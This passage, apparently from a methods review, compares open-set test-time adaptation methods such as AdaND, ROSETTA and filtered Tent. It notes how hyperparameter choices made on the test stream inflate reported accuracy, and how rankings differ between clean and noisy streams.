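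Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Zhu and colleagues chose 500 negative labels for ImageNet, the best value in a search on the test stream itself, and 100 for birds, cars, food and pets. With 1,000 labels on ImageNet, AccH dropped from 78.00% to 71.28%, below AdaND's 72.77% on the same outliers. For ROSETTA, the gap in OSCR between the best and worst loss weights was 2.18 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.9 on CIFAR-100-C, larger than its leads over UniEnt+ of 0.75 and 0.50. An operator with no labels can't run these searches. AdaND has an advantage here because Cao and colleagues used the same settings on all 11 datasets.

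Cao and colleagues are also unusual in reporting results on both clean and noisy streams and counting rejected known-class images as errors on both. Methods can rank differently on the two. On CIFAR-10, filtered Tent beat frozen CLIP when the stream had no outliers but lost to it when half the images were outliers.
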